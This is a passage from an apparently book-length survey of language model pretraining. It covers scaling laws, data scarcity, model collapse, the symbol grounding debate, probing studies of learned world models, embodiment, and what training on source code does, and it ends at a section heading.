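L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. No amount of training can bring the loss below E, because even a reader who knew everything about English could not be sure of a writer's next word. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and doubling the parameters reduces it by about 21 per cent. The third is the penalty for limited text, and doubling the text reduces it by about 18 per cent.

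The team used its results to build Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss, according to the formula, is:

A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

For GPT-3, the same calculation gives 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00, though the comparison is rough because DeepMind fitted the constants to its own text and tokens. GPT-3 had two and a half times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so GPT-3's compute could instead have trained a model of 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.96.

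A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier preference for large models to a 2020 study that extrapolated from the early part of training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the optimal ratio stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow if the exponents α and β are about equal. The published values are not quite equal. For the compute DeepMind spent on an earlier model, Gopher, the fitted formula recommends 40 billion parameters, while a refit to different text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) recommends 70 billion. The predicted losses differ by less than 0.01, so the choice hardly matters in practice.

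The rule also minimises only the compute used in training. Small models take less compute to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the rule suggests, which uses up the available text much faster. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the four models that played Shannon's game, has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 7,300 per parameter.

The formula becomes less reliable when predicting runs far from those used to fit it. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its errors grew when the test runs used more compute than the fitting runs.

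More importantly, the formula does not predict which abilities a model will have. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on the same amount of text. The formula predicts a loss of 2.09 for the smaller model and 2.00 for GPT-3, a difference of about 4 per cent. Yet the smaller model solved fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit additions, while GPT-3 solved 80 per cent. Sums make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model can get much better at them while its average loss barely changes. The scoring also exaggerates the jump, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each of three digits rises from 50 to 93 per cent, its score rises from about 12 to 80 per cent.

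Average scores over many tests are easier to predict than particular abilities. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) argues that models' average scores rise linearly with how well they compress text, which supports Mahoney's idea of compression as a general measure. But a developer who knows what loss next year's model will reach still cannot tell whether it will be able to do a particular task.

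### How much human text there is

The third term of the formula can shrink only as long as there is more text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They based this on the size of the indexed web, adjusted for quality and repeated use. If corpora kept growing as they had, the largest would equal the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or somewhat earlier if developers kept training small models on more text than the 20-token rule suggests. In the first version of the paper, in 2022, the researchers had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The estimate changed partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than researchers had assumed.

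The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 1.74 for a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens, with 20 tokens per parameter. That is 0.05 above the floor and 0.2 below Chinchilla's loss. If the formula held that far, training on all the text would achieve most of the possible improvement in prediction. But a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, as GPT-3's arithmetic shows, so it is hard to know how much ability the last 0.2 would add.

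Developers can also use the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that, for a fixed amount of compute, training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. Beyond that, the benefit of repetition shrank, eventually to nothing. Rewording the text also helps. In the technical report on its model *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training on a set of Wikipedia texts ten times with training on ten rewordings of them once each. The model trained on the rewordings answered about 29 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 24 per cent for the model trained on the repeated originals.

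### Training on generated text

Language models can produce unlimited text for their own training corpora, but the danger is that this text is less varied than human writing. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) found that a word of model output carries less information, on average, than a word of spoken or written American English.

Small losses of variety can build up when each model learns from text generated by the one before. A word that makes up one in every thousand words of a corpus has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of a thousand words. A model that learns only from that sample will never produce the word, so later models trained on its output cannot learn it. Rare words, unusual opinions and uncommon facts disappear first.

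Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of them. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the continuations alone, had that copy write the next set, and repeated the process for nine generations. The later models predicted real Wikipedia text worse than the first. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell much less when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every round.

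Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody throws away all human text when a new model comes out. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to the old. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they calculated the error exactly. With replacement, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When data accumulates, the newest batch in round n is only 1/n of the total, and its noise adds 1/n² of the original error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays within about 1.64 times its original value.

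They saw the same pattern in small language models. Replacing the old data made the models worse, but adding to it did not. These models were trained on simple children's stories written by larger models, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The reply is convincing about the particular collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described, because human writing from before 2020 still exists and developers can keep training on it. But preventing decline doesn't make a model better than its predecessor, and a model's unfiltered output adds no information about the world that the model did not already have. New information has to come from another source, such as a person who selects the good passages or a verifier that rejects wrong answers.

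### Whether scarcity has slowed progress

Donald Hobson's *A Data limited future* (August 2022) described what might happen if text ran short. AI would become good at anything people do often and record, but it would not make breakthroughs in AI research, because there are too few examples of breakthroughs to learn from. Hobson thought this could plausibly last more than a decade. A commenter, Logan Zoellner, pointed out that people learn from far less text than Chinchilla did, and that a program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself. Another commenter replied that self-play works only for things a computer can simulate with little computation. Hobson partly agreed about formal proofs, but doubted that a model could learn to connect them to the looser way mathematicians write and talk.

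In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to supply the text.

Corpora nevertheless kept growing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. That is 120 times the size of GPT-3's training corpus five years earlier, or growth of about 2.6 times a year. At that rate the largest corpora would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027, within the range Villalobos and colleagues gave. But Qwen3's corpus includes text that older Qwen models wrote or extracted from scanned documents, so its developers were looking beyond ordinary web pages well before the estimated stock would run out.

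Models also seem able to learn more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens, but as much compute as was useful. They trained several models on the same text, averaged their predictions and penalised large parameters much more heavily than is usual. They estimated that this could match the standard method with about a fifth of the text. They then trained a single model, an eighth of their combined size, that kept most of the benefit. Their corpus was thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla's, so it is less certain how much a developer with trillions of tokens would gain.

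This evidence does not settle whether more human text would improve current models. AI systems kept improving through 2025 and 2026, but developers were also training them on the models' own checked attempts at mathematics and programming, which requires no new human text. Results could therefore have improved even if pretraining was adding less. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a large amount of new human text, and there may no longer be enough of it to do this at the largest scale.

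## Whether a learner of symbols knows what they stand for, 1980 to 2026

A language model can finish the sentence "lemons taste ..." although it has never tasted anything. Philosophers argued about whether such a machine could know what a lemon is well before any machine could write a convincing sentence. They mostly agree that it lacks a person's connection between the word and the fruit, but disagree about how much of the word's meaning depends on that connection. If a machine is supposed to become capable through symbols alone, it also matters what it could not do without that connection.

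### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, using the rules, and hands back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

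Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and boxes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand it. Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, and he answered that the camera's signals would only reach him as more symbols, so a body would not help either. His argument does not count against a machine's performance, because he grants from the start that the answers are perfect, and a machine without understanding in his sense could still prove new theorems.

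The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and framed it as a problem about learning. If you know no Chinese and have only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, each definition leads you only to more Chinese words. An adult might still work out the meanings by using a first language and knowledge of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, but a learner without a first language has no such help. Harnad's remedy requires only some words to be connected directly to the senses. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is.

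Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the objection to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

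Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which produced nonsense. Current chatbots answer it sensibly, but this is weaker evidence against their argument than it seems, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot's training text contains plenty of advice about bears.

Bender and Koller's second, more exact case is a learner that reads all the correct Java code on GitHub but never sees any of it run, not even one sample input with its output. Then somebody asks it to execute a program. They thought this request was unfair, since nothing in the learner's data shows what the code does. They accepted that data pairing code with its effects could change this. Real collections of code contain a lot of such data, including comments, tutorials that print results, and tests asserting that add(2, 3) equals 5.

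### How much meaning text can carry

William Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out what a learner could get from assertions like that one if it could check whether any two expressions are equal. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can go through all possible expressions, shortest first, and stop at the first one equal to the expression it was given. Starting from 2+3, 1+4 or 10/2, it arrives at 5 each time. This doesn't teach it what five is, but it now represents expressions with the same meaning in the same way.

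The procedure fails when values depend on context, as they do for a variable in a program or the English word "here". Two expressions can agree in a million contexts and differ in the next, so a finite number of assertions may not be enough to determine whether they mean the same thing. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages of this kind, no program can determine this from finitely many assertions. Their theorem concerns perfect recovery of meaning. It doesn't rule out a learner that is right in nearly all the contexts people care about, which would still be very useful.

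In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill questioned whether pointing at things is so important to meaning. Nobody can point at a square root, yet the term still means something. On their view, a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts, and a model trained on text could acquire that role. The philosopher Guy Dove has described a related difficulty, which he calls the symbol ungrounding problem, for theories that tie words to the senses. People speak easily of a "body" of scientists or a "family" of technologies, though the usual sensory associations of those words only get in the way.

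Relations among concepts may still leave out part of what the concepts mean. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), the report of the Santa Fe Institute workshop where Dove spoke, gives an example from another philosopher, Lisa Miracchi. Similar nerve circuits detect flies in one species of frog and ants in another. The signals are alike, but they mean "fly" in one species and "ant" in the other because the frogs' surroundings differ.

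The grounding objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, the two subjects that the case for self-improvement relies on most. The number five is defined largely, perhaps entirely, by its relations to other numbers, and what a program does can also be written down in symbols.

### A board inside the model

Piantadosi and Hill also argued that one can tell whether a model has concepts only by looking at how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or objective. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this for the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap between their own. The researchers trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares such as F4. They gave it no board or rules. Each of the 60 playable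 squares was a separate token, with no indication that C4, for example, lies next to C5.

In games the model had not seen, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one particular move, of the four possible, still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

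To find out how the model did it, they used probes, which are small separate programs that take the model's internal numbers in the middle of a game and predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong when applied to an untrained model.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the model, but the model might not be using it. The researchers therefore adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to finding that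 a bystander who has only heard the moves has laid out the current position in two kinds of seeds.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model's representation of the board was simpler than it had appeared. The model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers identifies the squares with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, and adding a fixed list of numbers to them changes how the model records a square. But they also found that, late in the game, the model often computed the right moves before it had computed the board. It probably also uses shortcuts that become reliable when few squares are empty.

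The result holds beyond a single small model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT ran an experiment closer to the Java case. They trained a language model on about a million small programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the model never saw the steps in between. By the end of training, it wrote correct programs about 92 per cent of the time, and probes could recover the robot's position at intermediate steps.

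A probe might have learned to work out those steps by itself. To check, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions, so that "turn left", for example, might mean turning right, and trained new probes to find the robot's path under the changed meanings. These did worse, although the changed instructions were no harder to follow. The model had therefore kept track of what the original instructions do. This doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, who had deliberately withheld inputs and outputs from their learner. It does suggest that a learner can manage with little more than that. (Developers have since trained models on records of every step of a running program.)

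### Taxi routes

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model represents a board accurately. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until every column is full. A program that ignores the discs already played and always rates all seven columns equally likely still makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

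Their main experiment used journeys between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each journey consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the model had to predict the next direction. A model trained on shortest routes almost never proposed a turn that didn't exist. For new pairs of places, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could find the current intersection in 91 per cent of cases.

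The model met the usual standards for knowing Manhattan, but it scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated equivalent routes alike. Two routes are equivalent if they lead to the same corner and have the same destination, so the same ways onward should be open from there. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of another model, trained on random walks through the city. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so random mistakes alone don't explain the errors in the model's map.

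The faults showed up in practice when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1 per cent of the turns with other legal turns cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent for the model trained on shortest routes. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half of its turns replaced. Its training data included far more of the unusual situations that follow a wrong turn. The random-walk model was also larger and had trained on about 40 times as many tokens, so the variety in its data may not fully explain the difference.

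Othello models differed in a similar way. The model trained on random games usually treated two openings that led to the same board as equivalent, but the one trained on championship games mostly did not. Championship games contain few positions that only a poor move can reach.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler could describe the paths of the planets before Newton explained them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model would get from one to the other. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, wrote the positions as 20 billion tokens, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for.)

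The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had already been using the law should have needed few examples. To see which law the fine-tuned model was following, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

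They repeated the exercise with Othello. They assigned each board an arbitrary answer, 0 or 1, and trained the models on only a hundred examples. A model that relies on boards should give the same answer for different move lists that lead to the same board. The model with Othello training scored 0.70 out of 1 on this, and an identical network without that training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained model was also worse at telling different boards apart, and tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. In four other network designs, Othello training made answers for the same board more consistent but made the models worse at telling different boards apart. Even when probes can find a board inside a model, the model evidently does not always use it to learn something new.

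Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure on the tokens. The earlier study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated symbols. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was distorted. Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the positions it learned from, to make it robust to its own mistakes.

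The model still did not find Newton's law. When it could see 100 past positions, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, the force became almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse worse. There is a simple reason for this. If the positions are a short time Δt apart, then approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt²

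A model given only two positions has to supply the last term, but given 100 it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

The model that could see 100 positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors than a force calculated from two. So the training favoured Kepler's description, and more of the same training would probably not have led to Newton's. Liu and colleagues got the force by choosing a restriction that suits Newtonian physics, and found it with probes, which require someone to know what to look for. They did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier model had failed.

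Models that have read physics textbooks have a different problem, which is seeing when a law they know applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. They mentioned the planet and the sun in the prompt but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the answers were poor, although the models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked.

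### Models with an early cutoff date

The orbit experiment is a small version of a more ambitious test, in which a model trains only on text from before a discovery and then has to make that discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested trying this with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Models with early cutoff dates exist, though researchers have usually built them for other purposes. Ranke-4B, a family of models announced in late 2025 by researchers in Zurich and Cologne, is meant to let historians ask about the outlook of a period. The version with the earliest cutoff has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens of text from up to 1913. For that many parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.27, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3, which could not reliably add four-digit numbers. If such a model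 failed to find relativity, we would learn little about what text can teach.

Success would be hard to interpret too. Later knowledge can leak into a collection of old text through misdated documents, modern introductions and editors' notes. An examiner who knows the answer may also give it away through the choice of questions. Unsolved problems avoid these difficulties, and the largest current models can attempt them.

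### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has a quantitative argument against learning from text alone. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the total is:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A token of English text is roughly 4 bytes, so the amounts of text in the previous section can be put on the same scale.

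| Source | Tokens | Approximate bytes | Compared with the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text, 2020 | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10¹² | 1% |
| Chinchilla's training text, 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 5.6 × 10¹² | 5% |
| Qwen3's corpus, 2025 | 36 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 125% |
| Estimated stock of public human text | 300 trillion | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 10 times |

In 2020, a young child had received far more data through sight than a language model received in training. By 2025 the largest training corpora had matched the child's total, so the comparison no longer shows that a language model receives less data. It still shows that a few years of seeing provide as much data as a very large part of the internet.

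However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child's view of a room hardly changes from one second to the next, so most of the bytes repeat earlier ones. LeCun replies that a learner needs exactly this kind of redundancy, because a signal without it would be noise. That is fair, but it also means we can conclude very little from the number of bytes. A more direct objection is that children born blind receive nothing useful through the optic nerve and still learn to talk, reason and do mathematics. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their case is evidence against the importance of vision, not of the senses in general.

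A better argument for LeCun's side is that children learn language from far fewer words than models do. A four-year-old speaks fluently after hearing perhaps 30 million words, about a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training text. Something besides the words must make up the difference, perhaps the senses or a brain that evolution has prepared for language. Either way, this suggests that learning from text alone is inefficient, but it doesn't show that any part of mathematics or programming is impossible to learn from text.

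### Whether a body is necessary

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether intelligence requires a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, divide intelligence into motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think language models have shown that prediction needs no grounding, but they argue that the other three do need it. To have a goal, an agent must rank some states of its environment above others. To understand causes, it must act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it must do both. None of this requires the environment to be physical. Their example is an agent that lives on the internet, writes its own tools, keeps notes in files and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. A human helper handles tasks such as identity checks but contributes no ideas.

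Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They reason that every agent people agree is generally intelligent has a body, and that human abilities developed continuously from those of other animals. Language models, they write, may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and a body may be the key to actual general intelligence.

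The appeal to known examples is weak, since until recently nothing without a body had a chance to become intelligent. Ma and Narayanan also answer the appeal to biology. They think staying alive in a changing world requires intelligence because it is a long and difficult task, so a hard enough task in a rich enough digital world could have the same effect.

Part of the disagreement is about what "embodiment" means. Ma and Narayanan use it to mean being present in physical space. Fellous and colleagues also accept simulated bodies, as long as they have sensors, can act and obey some physics. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, call for embodied AI but use a definition wide enough to cover a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it. They also expect that future personal assistants could be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". By that definition, a program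 that learns by working at a computer terminal has a kind of body, so their call for embodiment is not an objection to such a program.

Some of the evidence that a learner needs a body is really evidence that it needs to act. Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which one kitten moved a carousel by walking, while another rode along and saw the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. Both kittens had bodies, but the passenger had no control over what it saw. A language model in pretraining has no such control either.

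People who lose the ability to move can still think, but this does not show that a mind could develop without movement. At the Santa Fe workshop, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that patients paralysed by certain drugs remain conscious and can think. Someone added that people with locked-in syndrome have written books by blinking. According to Millhouse and colleagues, the same commenter noted that these people had developed their abilities earlier, through ordinary contact with the world.

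The answer may also depend on what a machine is supposed to do. In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel argues that combining text, images and other data in one model will not produce human-level intelligence, and that interaction with an environment has to come first. He expects such models to be unable to reason about movement, plan it, or coordinate with people. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body, and they expect AI to become intelligent through embodiment first because it is hard to build a digital world that is both complex and consistent. For programming, though, ordinary computers already provide much of that world.

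## Training on source code, 2021 to 2026

GPT-3 could sometimes write a short program from a description, although OpenAI had not trained it for programming. To see how much they could improve this ability, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on source code. They called the result Codex and described it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Removing files that looked machine-generated left 159 gigabytes, and they trained on 100 billion tokens of it.

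OpenAI's researchers expected Codex to benefit from starting with GPT-3, which had already learned English. Codex learned faster this way, but it ended up no better than a model trained on code from scratch, perhaps because there was so much code to learn from.

### Scoring programs by running them

Codex was trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains many solutions to published programming exercises. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 164 new problems by hand, the HumanEval set. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12.

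HumanEval runs each program on an average of about eight tests and counts it as correct only if it passes them all. Earlier researchers had often scored programs by their resemblance to a reference solution, which works badly because programs that look alike can behave differently. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did.

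The largest Codex model solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the Codex model solved 70.2 per cent at least once.

The second figure is a pass@k score with k = 100. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs for each problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and calculated how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. If c of n programs are correct, the estimate for that problem is:

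pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 are correct. There are C(10, 2) = 45 ways to choose two of them and C(7, 2) = 21 ways to choose two wrong ones, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53 per cent. The score for the whole test is the average over all problems. (Squaring the 70 per cent failure rate gives 51 per cent instead. This shortcut comes out too low on average.)

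The gap between one attempt and a hundred also shows that Codex's chance of success varied widely between problems. If it had been 28.8 per cent on every problem, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. It was actually 90 per cent for adding 1 to every number in a list, 17 per cent for the odd-number problem, and 0.5 per cent for restoring a scrambled text. At 0.5 per cent, a hundred attempts succeed only about 39 per cent of the time. Codex had particular trouble with descriptions of many steps in a row, and with applying each operation to the right variable.

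Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 77.5 per cent when the researchers used the tests to pick the best program, and 44.5 per cent when they picked the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on having a verifier to identify a correct program.

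### Whether code helps with anything else

In 2022, Yao Fu and Tushar Khot suggested that training on code had helped OpenAI's later GPT-3 models reason step by step. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had changed several things at once and disclosed little about its training data.

Researchers therefore ran their own comparisons. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on text and code and compared it with PanGu, an existing model trained on text alone. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models, varying how much code they used and when they added it. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) looked for trends in performance as the share of code rose. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities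 of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared published models with related models that had received additional training on code.

| Study | Parameters | Amount of code | Better with code | Worse or little changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | None, or about a third | Analogies (32 to 36% correct), law (27 to 29%) | Science questions (46% either way) |
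| Aryabumi and colleagues | 470 million; 2.8 billion in some tests | 0 to 100% | Reasoning in ordinary language, best at 25% code | Factual knowledge, falling as code increases |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 0 to 90% | Arithmetic, turning sentences into formulas | Passive sentences, parts of words, general knowledge |
| Kim and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | 500 billion to 2 trillion extra tokens in the Llama and DeepSeek families | Keeping track of objects | Little change in the smallest Llama 2 and in Gemma |

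The evidence from Ma and colleagues is the weakest. They report that adding code to pretraining raised accuracy on logic questions from 36.36 to 40.90 per cent, but those figures would fit a rise from 8 to 9 right answers on a test of 22 questions. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion for the model without it, so the extra data might explain the improvement. When Ma and colleagues added code only in fine-tuning on questions and instructions, the 2.6-billion-parameter PanGu model did better on logic and law but worse on science and analogies. They concluded that code helps general reasoning most when it is added in pretraining, which is plausible, but differences this small cannot establish it.

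Aryabumi and colleagues varied the share of code in the training data while keeping the total amount of training equal. With 25 per cent code, their small model's reasoning score was 3.4 per cent higher in relative terms than with none (equivalent to a rise from 50 points to 51.7). The benefit lasted up to about 75 per cent code, but a model trained only on code did 18 per cent worse than one trained only on text. Knowledge of facts fell by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code and by 31 per cent at 75 per cent, as one would expect when code replaces text such as encyclopedias.

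The order of code and text in training mattered more than the share of code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of a mixture that was nine tenths text, scored 8.8 per cent higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, despite seeing less than half as much text. Another model started with equal parts code and text before switching to the same text-heavy mixture. It scored about 8 per cent higher than the text-only model on reasoning and 4 per cent higher on factual knowledge. At 2.8 billion parameters, models that finished on the text-heavy mixture still did better on natural-language tasks than one that stayed on the equal mixture, but they were much worse at programming.

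*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) reaches a similar figure by a different method, pooling results from many existing models. It estimates that models reason best in ordinary language when code makes up 15 to 25 per cent of their training data. Developers had already been increasing the share of code, which rose from 4.5 per cent of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 to 17 per cent for Llama 3.

A high share of code seems to lower some scores even when it doesn't replace any text, at least in models this small. Petty and colleagues also trained models that all read the same 132 billion tokens of text, with different amounts of code added. Scores for general knowledge and some language tasks still fell as code increased. The text that code replaces when the total is fixed therefore explains only part of the losses.

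Their clearest gain was on a task in which the model turns a sentence into a formula. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", for example, becomes:

eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))

The difficult cases use a familiar construction in a new place, such as "on the bed" attached to the subject when all the training examples had attached it to the object. Based on the trend lines, accuracy on these cases rises by about 15 percentage points as the share of code goes from 0 to 100 per cent. Across the large collection of other tasks, code did not significantly change the average result, but it made the results more varied, and the tasks that gained most gained more than chance would explain.

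Kim and colleagues tested models with a puzzle about boxes. The model reads what seven boxes contain, then up to twelve operations such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2", and has to list the final contents. An average score would be misleading because the original 7-billion-parameter Llama was right about 98 per cent of the boxes that nobody had touched, which requires only copying, and about 4 per cent of the others. Additional code clearly helped the larger Llama 2 models and DeepSeek with the boxes that had changed. Additional mathematics did very little, raising one 34-billion-parameter model from 45.5 to 47.9 per cent, though some of the mathematical training sets were very small. The larger problem is that a model with extra code has usually also had more training, so these comparisons cannot show that code caused the whole gain.

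### What a model might gain from code

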